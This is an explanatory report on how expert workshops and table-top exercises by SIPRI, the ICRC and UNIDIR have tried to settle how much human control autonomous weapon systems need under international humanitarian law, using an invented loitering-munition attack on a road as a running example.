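# How much human control over autonomous weapons? What expert scenario exercises have found

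## What the exercises try to settle

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once a person activates it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Most governments agree that people must keep some control over these weapons, but they disagree about what kind and how much. Since 2019, research institutes and international bodies have worked on that disagreement by bringing experts together, describing an invented attack that an AWS might carry out, and asking what human control the attack would require.

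Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts or bans particular arms, such as blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led the discussion since 2017. According to Anews, it now has a mandate for 2027 and 2028, but the legal form of any result is still undecided.

### One attack and three legal duties

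*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, describes an AWS as a weapon that strikes when its sensors register something that matches a "target profile". The profile is a general description of, say, the shape, speed or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The matching may or may not use artificial intelligence. A landmine meets the definition because the presence or touch of a person or vehicle sets it off. Some loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target and then strike it, also qualify, as do some of the guns that shoot down incoming missiles. The definition excludes drones that steer themselves but leave the choice of target to an operator, and software that only advises a commander.

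Suppose a commander wants to stop enemy troop carriers from using a road near a town. With a guided missile, the crew picks out one carrier on a screen and fires at it, knowing what the missile should hit, where and when. With an AWS, the commander might instead launch a loitering munition that carries the profile of a troop carrier, and set it to search ten kilometres of the road for two hours. The commander expects and wants a strike, but nobody on the commander's side knows which vehicle will trigger it, where or when, or who will be nearby. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a growing distance "in time, space and understanding" between the human decision to use force and its consequences.

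Landmines have always had that gap, but some newer weapons also search a wide area for their targets. Armed forces have mostly kept the gap narrow so far. The ICRC finds that they typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians, and nearly always with an operator who can step in. It also sees those practices loosening, and names loitering munitions as one reason.

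International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, sets three duties that bear on the attack on the road.

*Distinction* is the duty to attack only lawful targets. An object is a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and if destroying it, in the circumstances of that moment, offers a definite military advantage. An armoured troop carrier usually qualifies because it is military by nature. If the enemy runs short of carriers and requisitions civilian vans, a van is a target while it takes soldiers to the front, but not after that use ends. If the commander widens the munition's target profile to cover vans or utility trucks, it will also match the trucks of fleeing civilians. The ICRC would call the attack indiscriminate from the start if the commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles on the road to trigger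 a strike. People are harder to classify than vehicles, because a soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands may look to a sensor much like one who is about to shoulder the rifle and fire.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Both the harm and the advantage can change during the two hours. An attack on a carrier would endanger more civilians if it were beside a full bus than if it were on an empty stretch of road. Destroying the carrier also matters more while it is bringing reinforcements to a battle than when it is driving back empty afterwards.

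*Precautions* are the feasible steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military needs. Attackers must do what they can to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The missile crew can hold fire if a bus pulls up beside the carrier, but a commander with no link to the munition cannot. The ICRC concludes that the duty may sometimes require the commander to use the missile instead, if it is available and would let a person intervene. It also says that including a technical feature such as automatic self-deactivation does not by itself meet the duty.

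All three duties depend on the facts at the moment of the strike, but the commander decides at launch. The ICRC interprets the attack as beginning when the weapon is activated, so the commander has to judge in advance every strike the munition could make, anywhere on the road and at any time in the two hours. The ICRC acknowledges that other lawyers date the start of an attack differently. Under its interpretation, ten kilometres and two hours may already be too much to foresee, and a shorter road and flight would make the judgement easier.

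The ICRC argues that a person must make these judgements because IHL addresses people. Some of its rules refer to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and terms such as "definite military advantage" require an assessment of context and value that no one can reduce to a number. The British Ministry of Defence took another view in a 2011 doctrine note, quoted at length in *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36. The note describes a human-authorised strike by an unmanned aircraft and says it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire on its own sensor data. That would be "entirely legal", the ministry wrote, provided that someone could show that the controlling system had assessed the legal principles appropriately. Article 36 replied that proportionality has no correct answer for software to find, because the rule does not fix the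 point at which civilian harm becomes excessive, and lawyers and states apply it differently. It added that the rule's authority rests on people who could break it and choose not to.

The dispute is about what the law requires. If it requires a result, such as few civilian deaths and no unlawful targets, a good enough machine could in principle achieve it. Some scholars add that a machine might do better than a frightened or exhausted soldier. *Meaningful Human Control of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Riebe, Schmid and Reuter, 2020) reports both this position and the opposing one. If the law requires a person to make the judgement and answer for it, no improvement in accuracy is enough. The ICRC holds this second view and has called for a new treaty, but it concedes that states disagree about how much of this follows from existing law.

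### "Meaningful human control"

In March 2013 a British minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems "will always be under human control". Article 36 welcomed the promise the following month and found it too vague to test. Even a fully autonomous weapon has someone who sets its parameters, the group pointed out, and it considered that "clearly not sufficient". It asked the government to commit itself to *meaningful* human control over individual attacks, and listed what this would need at a minimum:

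- information: the operator and the planners know the target area, the reason why any specific object has come up as a target, the aims of the mission, and the likely effects of the weapon there
- action: a person takes a positive step to start the attack
- accountability: those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome

The commander took a positive step by launching the loitering munition and can be held accountable for it. But the commander lacks information about the target, because at launch there is no specific vehicle to know about. It is harder to say whether the munition's two hours over the road count as one attack. Article 36 accepted that a single attack may include several target objects, but held that control stops being meaningful once a weapon makes multiple attacks that each need their own timely consideration. It did not explain how to distinguish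 one attack on several objects from multiple attacks.

In June 2013 a minister told the House of Commons that a few defensive systems could already run in automatic mode, but that "there is always a person involved in setting the parameters", according to Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013). He meant this as reassurance, but Article 36 had rejected that level of involvement as too little two months earlier. Both sides continued to speak of human control.

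The phrase still spread quickly. Article 36 (2015) urged it on British members of parliament, explaining that control had to be more than a person pressing a button on a computer's instruction. In April 2016, Human Rights Watch and IHRC used it in the title of a memorandum to the CCW delegates, *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016). Article 36 noted in *UK government* that the British government had come to see working definitions of autonomous weapons and of "human control" as "an essential first step" for the 2017 talks.

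Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) explain why so many delegations could accept the phrase "meaningful human control". It is easy to understand, it lets people avoid the hard question of where automation ends and autonomy begins, and its "constructive ambiguity" helps them to keep talking. But the ambiguity also let people interpret the phrase differently. Riebe and colleagues reviewed 43 documents, most of them from the 2018 UN talks, and found divergent understandings of it. Some governments preferred other words, such as "appropriate levels of human judgement" or "sufficient level of human involvement". According to Boulanin and colleagues, those who use these various phrases agree that people must exert some control over the use of force in specific attacks, but disagree about how and when they should do so. In 2019 the GGE likewise called for further clarification of the "type and degree"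 of interaction between people and machines.

Years later, Article 36 told delegates that its own phrase, "meaningful human control", and the newer "context-appropriate human judgement and control" were each an "overarching shorthand" that would have substance only through more specific rules, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

### Type of control and level of control

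"Type and degree" covers two separate questions. The type of control is how people constrain the weapon. They can limit the weapon itself, for instance by giving the munition a profile that fits only troop carriers. They can limit where and when they use it, perhaps by closing the road to civilians first. Or they can supervise it and step in.

The level of control is how much human involvement a task requires, from direct operation to none. Specialists describe the levels by the operator's place in a "loop" of decision and action.

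| Level | How the work divides | In the attack on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Full direct control | The operator performs the task and the system has no autonomy in it | The operator finds the carrier, aims and fires |
| Human in the loop | The system performs the task, but a person must approve specific actions | The munition finds a carrier and waits for approval to strike |
| Human on the loop | The system acts by itself while a person watches and can correct or abort | The munition strikes unless the operator calls it off |
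| Human off the loop | The system acts without supervision or the possibility of intervention | The munition searches and strikes with no link to anyone |

Each level of human control applies to a task, so one weapon can have several levels. The munition may fly its search pattern unsupervised but still need a person's approval before it dives. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, noted an emerging consensus in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that people should control at least the lethal functions, though not necessarily manually.

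The roboticist Noel Sharkey worked out a finer scale from research on how people supervise machines. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, he judges each level by the kind of human reasoning it allows. Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems* (2018) records that when he presented the scale to delegates that year, he included a level between the operator selecting the target unaided and the operator approving the machine's choice. At this level, the machine offers several targets and the operator picks one. He was sceptical of this level and those below it because people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. An operator with a list tends to assume that one of the options must be right, and an operator who only approves does not look for evidence against the strike.

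The level of human control alone cannot show whether that control is adequate. A munition with nobody in the loop may leave little room for an unlawful strike if it flies over a closed road for only ten minutes. The risk could well be greater with a munition flying over a crowded market, where a person in the loop has three seconds to approve each target, even though the level of control is nominally higher.

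### Why organisers turned to scenarios

People who argue about autonomous weapons in general are often thinking of different weapons. A minister told the Commons in June 2013 that fully autonomous weapon systems did not yet exist and were unlikely to for many years, if ever. Under the ICRC's definition, mines are rudimentary autonomous weapons, so armies have long used them. Spazian and colleagues found three main approaches to defining autonomous weapons, based on the weapon's technical features, the role of the human, or the tasks the weapon does alone. One delegate may have in mind a ship's gun firing at missiles over open sea, and another a swarm that hunts people in a city. Each may be right about the control that weapon needs, but they will still disagree over a sentence meant to cover both.

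Even when the weapon is agreed, say a loitering munition, a careful officer or lawyer can't say how much human control it needs without more information. According to Spazian and colleagues, the right type and level of control in an operation depend on the system's technical characteristics, the doctrine and rules of engagement that apply to it, the target, the surroundings, the enemy, what the force gains or loses by using autonomy there, and the law.

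A scenario exercise is a structured discussion in which participants judge an invented but realistic use of a weapon. A table-top exercise is one form. The organisers specify facts such as the munition, the road, the enemy and the state of the radio link, and the participants say what control they would want and why. The organisers can then put civilians on the road, or cut the link, and ask again. Experts may still disagree, but they are judging the same attack. The organisers' choice of facts can, however, bias the answers.

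Most participants have legal, military or technical knowledge and come from governments, armed forces, universities and campaign groups. Their numbers vary a good deal. Boulanin and colleagues thank 29 speakers and participants by name for a two-day workshop that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the Red Cross held in June 2019. One of them was Richard Moyes, who had written on meaningful human control for Article 36. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) ran a larger series between September 2020 and June 2021, with 198 experts from 75 countries, according to *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand, 2021). The participants discussed the technical, military and legal consequences of autonomy at various steps of an attack, and UNIDIR wanted the results to give negotiators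 a "common knowledge base".

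## The 2019 SIPRI and Red Cross workshop: three kinds of control

By 2016 governments broadly agreed that people must keep control over weapons and the use of force, but they were less clear about what type and how much. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) describes that gap in its account of an expert meeting in Versoix, near Geneva, on 15 and 16 March 2016. Representatives of 20 states attended, along with 14 specialists in robotics, law, policy and ethics.

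The ICRC hoped that weapons already in service would help show where the limits should lie. One speaker described C-RAM, a gun system that defends military bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. It finds, tracks and fires at them by itself, but a commander decides when to switch it on, watches it and can switch it off. Its computer uses the flight paths of civilian aircraft to work out the zones in which it will fire, and bullets that miss their target destroy themselves. Participants asked whether such fast weapons leave enough time for a person to step in. The speaker replied that C-RAM runs only for limited periods. His answer relied on a limit on duration rather than on supervision, and the Stockholm workshop three years later examined when one can replace the other.

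In April 2018 the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), a group of researchers funded by the German foreign ministry, presented a range of options for control at an event during the UN talks. According to Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* (2018), the option with the most control has a person who frequently checks the situation and must act to start the attack. The option with the least is "boxed autonomy", in which nobody follows the situation live or can step in immediately. People gather all the information and set the safeguards before launch, and the machine follows preset routines if it detects a problem. iPRAW later described the box as constraints in time and space.

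For the loitering munition in the earlier example, the box would be ten kilometres of road, two hours of flight, the profile of a troop carrier and an instruction to shut down if the navigation failed. iPRAW did not recommend this as the normal arrangement. Its *Focus on the Human-Machine Relations in LAWS* concluded that machines should depend on people in carrying out an attack, and that operators need enough control for the attack to reflect their intention.

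### Two days in Stockholm

SIPRI and the ICRC held their workshop on 17 and 18 June 2019. The Dutch, Swedish and Swiss foreign ministries funded the project. Several of the 29 people thanked in the report had already helped shape the debate. Richard Moyes, Merel Ekelhof, Martin Hagström and Ludovic Righetti had spoken at Versoix, and Anja Dahlmann had presented boxed autonomy in 2018.

The organisers wanted to know what type and degree of human control is necessary in practice. They gave the participants invented but realistic uses of autonomous weapons on land, in the air, on the surface of the sea and under water, and then varied the facts. As Boulanin and colleagues recount in the report of June 2020, the variables included:

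- the surroundings, and whether civilians or soldiers who had surrendered or been wounded might be there
- the target profile
- the weapon's sensors, radio link, destructive effect and ability to loiter
- how far the weapon relied on machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote

The report does not include the scenarios or the number of participants who gave each answer. Its findings are the authors' own, and they warn that participants may not share them. The report is therefore better evidence of the organisers' conclusions than of agreement among the 29 experts.

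Boulanin and colleagues report that the participants split, as the British Ministry of Defence and Article 36 had, over whether a good enough machine could take over the judgements that IHL requires. Both groups still expected at least the same three kinds of practical measure: people should control the weapon's parameters, control the environment in which they use it, and supervise it with the ability to intervene. Those who thought a machine could take over the judgements saw these measures as a response to technical weaknesses that engineers might one day overcome, while the others saw them as a permanent part of complying with the law.

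Armed forces had used all three kinds of control for decades before the workshop, and C-RAM combines them. The workshop's contribution was examining how they fit together when circumstances change.

### The three kinds of control

*Limits on the weapon's parameters* restrict what it may attack, where, for how long and with what effect. For example, a ship's defensive gun can be restricted to firing at incoming missiles. A weapon's designer or user can also mark schools and hospitals as off limits, cap its flight time, or make it self-destruct if it leaves a set area.

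Such limits work best with objects that are military by nature, such as missiles and warships, because these remain lawful targets while the weapon operates. A target profile cannot show whether the enemy is using a bridge or a requisitioned van. Limits on the target can also leave other dangers in place. A speaker at Versoix imagined a ground robot that has strict instructions about what to attack but is completely free to choose how to get there, and causes damage by driving through a village.

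*Control of the environment* means using the weapon where there are no civilians, or keeping them away while it operates. At sea, a navy can declare and enforce an exclusion zone for civilian ships. On land, soldiers can put up barriers and warning signs, but these may not be enough. Armies fenced off and marked minefields, yet Boulanin and colleagues judge that this ultimately failed to reduce the risk to civilians, and in 1997 the Ottawa treaty banned anti-personnel mines.

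*Human supervision and intervention* means that a person watches the weapon and can veto a strike, abort the mission or take over. For example, some armoured vehicles carry a system that automatically shoots down incoming anti-tank rockets, and the operator can switch it off when the surroundings make it too dangerous to use. Supervision needs a radio link, a display of the target and its surroundings, and time to react. The delay between the operator's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes.

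Boulanin and colleagues class a weapon that waits for a person to approve each target as remote-controlled, not autonomous. But they add that if the person merely rubber-stamps the machine's choice, the weapon may in effect be an autonomous one "masquerading" as remote-controlled.

Supervision also takes people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula that Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke worked out for the safe operation of robots:

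number of people = number of vehicles + number of payloads + 1

The extra person is a safety officer. Four loitering munitions with one payload each would need nine people, so an army would not save personnel by using them.

The classification caught on. UNIDIR (2022) described the same three kinds of control as "now widely considered" to impose practical limits on autonomous weapons.

### When one kind can replace another

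Suppose the commander's road runs through open country, and an operator watches through the munition's camera and can call off the strike. Then the commander learns that the enemy will probably jam the radio link.

Boulanin and colleagues write that the risk of jamming makes other controls more important, such as limits on the type of target and a fail-safe mechanism. The commander could cut the flight from two hours to fifteen minutes and the search area from ten kilometres of road to one. The target profile could cover a single model of armoured carrier, and the munition could shut itself down when its time runs out. The commander could also send a reconnaissance drone first and launch only if there are no civilians on that stretch of road. These measures might be enough, since Boulanin and colleagues accept that a weapon used against objects may not need live supervision in some narrow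 circumstances, if the other two kinds of control make the user sufficiently certain that civilians and other protected people are not at risk.

If the same road ran through the middle of an enemy-held town, the commander could not close the streets, and a bus could pull up beside a carrier well within fifteen minutes. Boulanin and colleagues argue that where targets are among civilians and circumstances change quickly, the user cannot foresee the effects from the plan alone. Live supervision is one of the measures that would have to compensate, but the jamming prevents it. The commander would have to use a different weapon or give up the attack.

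The exchange also fails if the munition targets soldiers on foot, even on an empty plain. A soldier may surrender or be wounded seconds before the strike, which would make the attack unlawful. Neither closing the area to civilians nor using a profile that accurately recognises soldiers solves this problem. Boulanin and colleagues therefore expect weapons used against people to always need supervision or a person's approval for each target.

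Supervision sometimes cannot work, such as when many missiles approach a ship at once and the crew has no time to judge each one. Stricter limits on the weapon and control of the surrounding sea and air then have to compensate. They have a good chance of doing so, because an incoming missile is plainly military and has nobody on board.

The engineers who design the munition and the lawyers who review it can rule out some bad uses, but they do not know the conditions at the time and place of a particular attack. Boulanin and colleagues regard this earlier work as necessary but insist that it cannot replace control at the point of use.

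The report is less consistent about whether an attack can ever go without one of the three kinds of control. It says in one passage that all three would need to be combined in every foreseeable scenario, and in another that this is true of "most" scenarios. Yet its exception for weapons used against objects allows attacks without live supervision. That exception would permit boxed autonomy in a few places, while a strict requirement for all three kinds would rule it out everywhere.

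### Legal, ethical and military reasons

Boulanin and colleagues give three sets of reasons for human control, and these do not always call for the same measures.

The legal reasons start from the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions. To meet them, users must be reasonably certain what the weapon will do in an attack and be able to limit its effects. The authors point to the need for value judgements, the changes that can occur between launch and strike, and the weapon's own behaviour, which is never wholly predictable, especially if its software keeps learning after activation.

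Some ethical reasons for human control concern results. Control is worth having if it reduces harm, but people may disagree about whose harm counts most. A commander may feel obliged to send an autonomous weapon to spare their own soldiers, while the people in the town care mainly about the danger to themselves.

Other ethical reasons concern the decision to kill. On this view, a person must think about each use of force and answer for it, out of respect for those who may die, including soldiers. Applied strictly, this requirement would rule out almost every autonomous weapon that endangers people or their property, except possibly those that attack uninhabited military targets such as missiles and drones. Requiring a human decision also protects the freedom to show mercy. A soldier can choose not to shoot even when shooting is lawful, but a weapon that fires whenever its sensor readings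 match a profile does not allow that choice. A programmer could make the weapon recognise a white flag, but it would still not detect any other reason to hold back.

The military reasons are more mixed. Commanders want to avoid hitting their own troops, keep each attack in line with the wider plan, and stop the enemy from fooling the weapon with decoys, all of which favour human control. They also have reasons to want weapons that react faster than people and keep working when the radio link is lost, which favours giving up some control.

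In missile defence at sea, these reasons lead to the same conclusion. Speed makes approval of each shot impractical, the targets are military, and even the strict ethical view may allow an exception. The reasons lead to different conclusions when the target is a group of enemy soldiers on an empty plain and the communications link is jammed. The commander has a military reason to use an autonomous weapon. People who think the law is concerned only with effects could accept its use in principle if it could reliably recognise surrender, but those who think a person must make each decision to kill could not, however reliable the weapon was.

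Military safety can also require more than the law does. IHL does not protect troops from their own side's weapons in the way it protects civilians, but an army will still want its troops out of the area.

Boulanin and colleagues combine these demands in a two-part requirement. The user must have reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in the specific environment, and must exercise judgement and intent over the use of force in the specific attack. Better technology could help a great deal with the first part but cannot satisfy the second, because the second is about what the person does.

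### Why states struggle to name a limit

SIPRI next examined the legal question separately, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac 2021). The ICRC's 2026 paper has the same title. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac drew on a series of online expert discussions held in June 2020. They argue that lawful use has at least three conditions. People must be able to foresee whether the weapon's effects would be unlawful, manage its operation so that those effects stay within the law, and trace what happened back to the people responsible. They then asked what "type and degree of human–machine interaction" would secure these conditions, and found no general answer in IHL.

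This is difficult partly because states also disagree about whether the law requires a result or a human judgement. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac cite papers by Israel, Russia and the United States for the view that results matter most, and Switzerland, among others, for the view that people must make the judgement. Papers by Germany, Australia and the United Kingdom illustrate a middle position, in which only people are responsible but they may, and perhaps should, rely on machines where that is likely to reduce harm.

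The choice between these positions determines how far one kind of control can replace another. If only effects matter, a weapon that is predictable enough needs no supervision. If the law requires human judgement, some human involvement is always necessary, however much the weapon improves. In 2019 the GGE agreed that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons. The authors pointed out that this leaves open how much of the decision a person must make, and asked governments to say whether some human–machine interaction is always necessary, regardless of the weapon and where it is used.

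They also broke the problem into smaller questions about who must do what, when and where. For the munition on the road, governments would have to say whether the commander alone must judge the attack or several people can share the task. They would also have to say how long before the strike the commander may make that judgement, and how large an area it may cover.

Even governments that agree on the law's purpose would find these questions hard, because the answers depend on context. The GGE had accepted that no single approach could fit every weapon and situation, as an ICRC blog post about the SIPRI study noted in November 2021. The "difficult and vexing question", according to the post, was how a state would work out what a given situation needs, and on what basis.

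The 2019 workshop suggests how large that task is. Boulanin and colleagues list thirteen characteristics that affect how much control is necessary: six of the weapon, four of the environment and three of the user. Even if each had only two possible values, there would be 8,192 combinations. A government that proposed a maximum operating time of fifteen minutes would quickly meet objections from both sides, because fifteen minutes is far too long over a crowded market and may be too short for a gun that protects a ship in empty waters. This helps explain why so many governments prefer words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient", which avoid these objections by leaving the limit unstated.

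SIPRI returned to the subject at an in-person workshop in November 2022. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), the resulting report, aimed to identify common ground on what the law permits, prohibits and requires, and where governments still had to clarify their views. SIPRI said the law's interpretation was still unclear or disputed in some respects. Goussac co-wrote all three reports and Boulanin the first two, so they are better read as one line of research than as three independent findings.

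Some general rules are possible even though the control needed depends on context. Boulanin and colleagues advised states against writing human control into technical specifications. They thought it more effective to limit specific types of autonomous weapon and the circumstances of their use, and to require supervision. Their conclusion about weapons that attack people resembles a general rule. It applies on an empty plain as well as in a town, because a soldier can surrender in either. Weapons that attack objects are harder to cover with a single rule, and in its next scenario exercise, SIPRI (2024) asked experts about variations of one invented weapon, the Beta-100.

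## The UNIDIR table-top exercises of 2020 and 2021: how much control at each step of an attack

The Stockholm workshop dealt mainly with types of control. Fifteen months later, UNIDIR examined the level of control by splitting an attack into steps and asking experts how much of each step a person should do.

UNIDIR ran six regional exercises between September 2020 and June 2021, while the Group of Governmental Experts was working under a 2020–2021 mandate to produce recommendations by consensus. Together the exercises covered every inhabited continent. Governments nominated some of the 198 participants, and UNIDIR invited the others as independent experts. Persi Paoli and colleagues put the number of countries at 75, although their appendix lists 71. The list includes Russia, Ukraine, India and the United States, but not China or Israel, which both make loitering munitions.

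The negotiators could not agree on a report for the treaty's review conference in December 2021, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*.

### The iceberg

UNIDIR built the exercises on a diagram that it calls "the iceberg". Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force*, use it to show how decisions at different levels of command lead to an attack. The strike is the visible tip, and the earlier decisions lie under water. The Spanish edition, UNIDIR's *El elemento humano en las decisiones sobre el uso de la fuerza* (2023), lists 24 decisions and tasks, 18 of which come before the mission starts. For the loitering munition on the road, the layers would look roughly like this, from the bottom up:

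- *Political level:* a government or the UN Security Council decides that military intervention is necessary and sets its aims.
- *Strategic level:* commanders turn those aims into military objectives and settle which groups of targets, such as transport, the force may attack. The force also receives its rules of engagement, the orders on when and how it may use force.
- *Operational level:* staff propose the troop carriers as targets, check that an attack would be lawful and useful, choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. A commander approves the target, perhaps with limits.
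- *Tactical planning:* planners study the road, the daily movements of civilians and the way the warhead scatters fragments. They also prepare for mishaps such as a lost radio link.
- *Tactical execution:* the munition searches the road and strikes.

At the strategic level, political leaders may set a threshold for civilian casualties above which a commander must ask a higher authority for permission. This threshold only determines who must approve an attack. No one may approve a disproportionate attack, even if expected casualties are below the threshold. For example, if the threshold is five and the planners expect three deaths, the commander does not have to ask, but the attack is still unlawful if three deaths would be excessive for the military advantage.

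The time available for these steps varies. If intelligence reports the convoy days ahead, the staff can plan a deliberate attack. If a drone spots it twenty minutes before it reaches the town, they go through largely the same steps in a hurry, which armed forces call dynamic targeting. According to Digital Watch's *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020), the model leaves out self-defence and sudden contact between enemy forces. It therefore does not cover soldiers who run into the carriers by surprise and open fire.

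A government could cite the lower layers of the iceberg and claim that people had controlled the attack thoroughly, since they chose the road, the type of target and the warhead. A critic could point out that none of those people would know that a bus had just stopped beside the carrier. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, an article for a military readership, agrees with the Stockholm report that earlier human input cannot replace control in use. The legal experts in UNIDIR's exercises held that the legal assessment of an attack starts long before the mission, but that someone or something must check again at the time of the strike because the battlefield changes.

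After a pilot, UNIDIR dropped the decisions that come before an attack from the exercise, to leave more time for the execution of the attack, and planned a further set of exercises on those earlier decisions. This made the discussion manageable, but participants had to judge a strike without knowing the orders and plans behind it. Some objected that they needed to know more about their own forces, the enemy's capabilities and the wider situation before they could say how much autonomy was acceptable.

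### Five steps, four levels and four scenarios

The exercise divided the execution of an attack into five steps:

- *Find:* move through the battlefield and look for the target, using intelligence and live data.
- *Fix and track:* establish where the target is and that it is the right one, then follow it and watch its surroundings.
- *Target:* make the final checks, including the risks of the attack, the rules of engagement and IHL.
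- *Engage:* release the weapon, or suspend or cancel the attack.
- *Assess:* evaluate the effect and decide what to do next, including whether to attack again.

For each step of an attack, participants chose full direct control or a human in, on or off the loop. They did this first without a scenario, so that those with no military background could get used to the steps and everyone could raise general concerns, and then for each of four scenarios. Nobody played a side, unlike in UNIDIR's 2018 exercise on armed drones. *Tabletop Exercise on Armed UAVs* (Herby, 2018) describes four teams acting as rival states in that exercise.

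All four scenarios took place on land, in a war between two states. The target could be fixed or mobile, inhabited or uninhabited, and its location known or unknown. The risks of civilian casualties and of damage to civilian or dual-use (both civilian and military) infrastructure could each be low or high. Some of that infrastructure, such as housing, was on a list of places the force must not strike.

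These five pairs alone allow 32 combinations, and UNIDIR used four. That was enough for a discussion, and UNIDIR did not aim to catalogue permissible uses, but four scenarios are too few to separate the effects of the factors. If participants accepted less control when the location was known and few civilians were nearby, nobody can tell from four scenarios how much each fact contributed.

Suppose, for example, that the carriers are attacked on the road and that the road runs through the town. They are then mobile, inhabited targets at an unknown location, and the risk to civilians is high. The table shows what each of the 20 possible answers would mean in practice.

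| Step | Full direct control | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human off the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | The operator steers the munition and searches the video for carriers | The software suggests each stretch of road to search and the operator approves it | The munition searches by itself and the operator can redirect it | The munition searches and nobody watches |
| Fix and track | The operator identifies a carrier and keeps the camera on it | The software reports a match and the operator confirms it before tracking starts | The munition follows a match unless the operator corrects it | The munition follows anything that fits its profile |
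| Target | The operator looks for civilians and judges whether the strike would be lawful | The software checks the strike against preset limits and the operator accepts or rejects the result | The software's result stands unless the operator overrules it | The software's result stands |
| Engage | The operator flies the munition into the carrier | The munition dives once the operator approves | The munition dives unless the operator calls it off | The munition dives and nobody can stop it |
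| Assess | The operator inspects the damage and decides whether to send a second munition | The software recommends a second strike and the operator decides | The software launches a second strike unless the operator stops it | The software decides alone |

A participant picks one cell in each row. One participant might let the munition search off the loop, have an operator confirm the match, require direct control for the legal checks, and accept approval for the strike and the assessment. With four levels at each of five steps, this scenario allows 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations.

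UNIDIR asked for the "most suitable" level of control, which meant something different to each profession. Technical experts judged what artificial intelligence and autonomous systems could do at the time and in the near future. Military experts judged what advantage autonomy would bring, and legal experts judged whether it would be lawful. The military and legal experts were to base their answers on realistic system performance.

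### What each profession chose

Persi Paoli and colleagues report tendencies in the answers but give no tally for each step and scenario. Their findings are easiest to compare in a table.

| Step | Technical experts | Military experts | Legal experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find, fix and track | On or off the loop | On or off the loop | In the loop where the risk to civilians was higher |
| Target, higher risk to civilians | Open to in the loop | Open to in the loop | More often full direct control |
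| Target, lower risk | Open to less strict control | Open to less strict control | Open to less strict control |
| Engage, most scenarios | Stricter human control than at other steps, with no breakdown by profession | As for technical experts | As for technical experts |
| Engage, location known and risk low or absent | Almost even spread over all four levels, with no breakdown by profession | As for technical experts | As for technical experts |
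| Assess | Mostly full direct control or in the loop | Spread over in, on and off the loop | Mostly full direct control or in the loop |

All three groups were most willing to hand over the search, though even here the lawyers were more cautious than the others. One reason for caution is that if the munition mistakes a bus for a carrier at the fix step, every later step starts from that mistake.

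The difference at the target step bears more directly on the dispute over what IHL requires. With a human in the loop, a person approves an assessment made by software, while under full direct control the person makes it. In the town, that includes judging whether destroying one carrier is worth the danger to people in the street. The legal experts' preference for direct control therefore fits the view that the law demands a human judgement, although Persi Paoli and colleagues do not say that this was the experts' reason.

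It was also only a preference. The legal experts did not think that people keep "legal ownership" of an attack only by performing every step themselves. Depending on the circumstances, they considered that an operator who approves the system's actions, or who can veto them, might be enough. (Whether such an operator really checks anything is a separate, empirical matter.)

The surprising answers at the engage step were for a target at a known location with few or no civilians at risk, such as an unmanned radar station in a desert. They were spread almost evenly over four levels of control, so about half were on or off the loop, where the weapon strikes without a person's approval. One possible explanation is that the choice of level matters less in this case. A crew that fires an ordinary missile at a radar station's coordinates may also have no way to stop it, and with either weapon there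 is little uncertainty about which object will be hit and who will be near it. Persi Paoli and colleagues do not offer an explanation.

Participants' answers varied most on the assess step, perhaps because it combines two different tasks. One is counting wrecked vehicles from a video, which many people would give to software, and the other is deciding whether to attack again, which is a new decision to use force. A participant thinking of the first task could reasonably choose a lower level of control than one thinking of the second.

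The differences between professions are hard to interpret because the groups were answering different questions. An engineer who chose a human in the loop for the target step may have meant that software could manage the check with someone's approval, while a lawyer who chose direct control meant that the law required more. Both could be right. A government that wants to field the weapon needs it to work, to be useful and to be lawful, so it cannot simply average the three answers. If the law forbids leaving the check to software, the government cannot do so, even if the software is capable of it.

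### Why one step depends on another

Participants recognised that they could not judge any step by itself. According to Persi Paoli and colleagues, how much autonomy is acceptable at one step may depend on how much there is at the steps before and after it. The legal experts made the same point about what the law permits.

Suppose one expert wants a person to make all the checks at the target step but lets the munition complete the strike alone, as a fire-and-forget missile does. A second expert lets software make the checks but wants a person to fly the munition into the carrier. Both keep a person involved in every attack, but a step-by-step tally would show them disagreeing at both steps, with one of them choosing "off the loop" each time. Combining the two "off the loop" answers would produce a weapon that checks the target and strikes it with nobody involved, which neither expert accepted.

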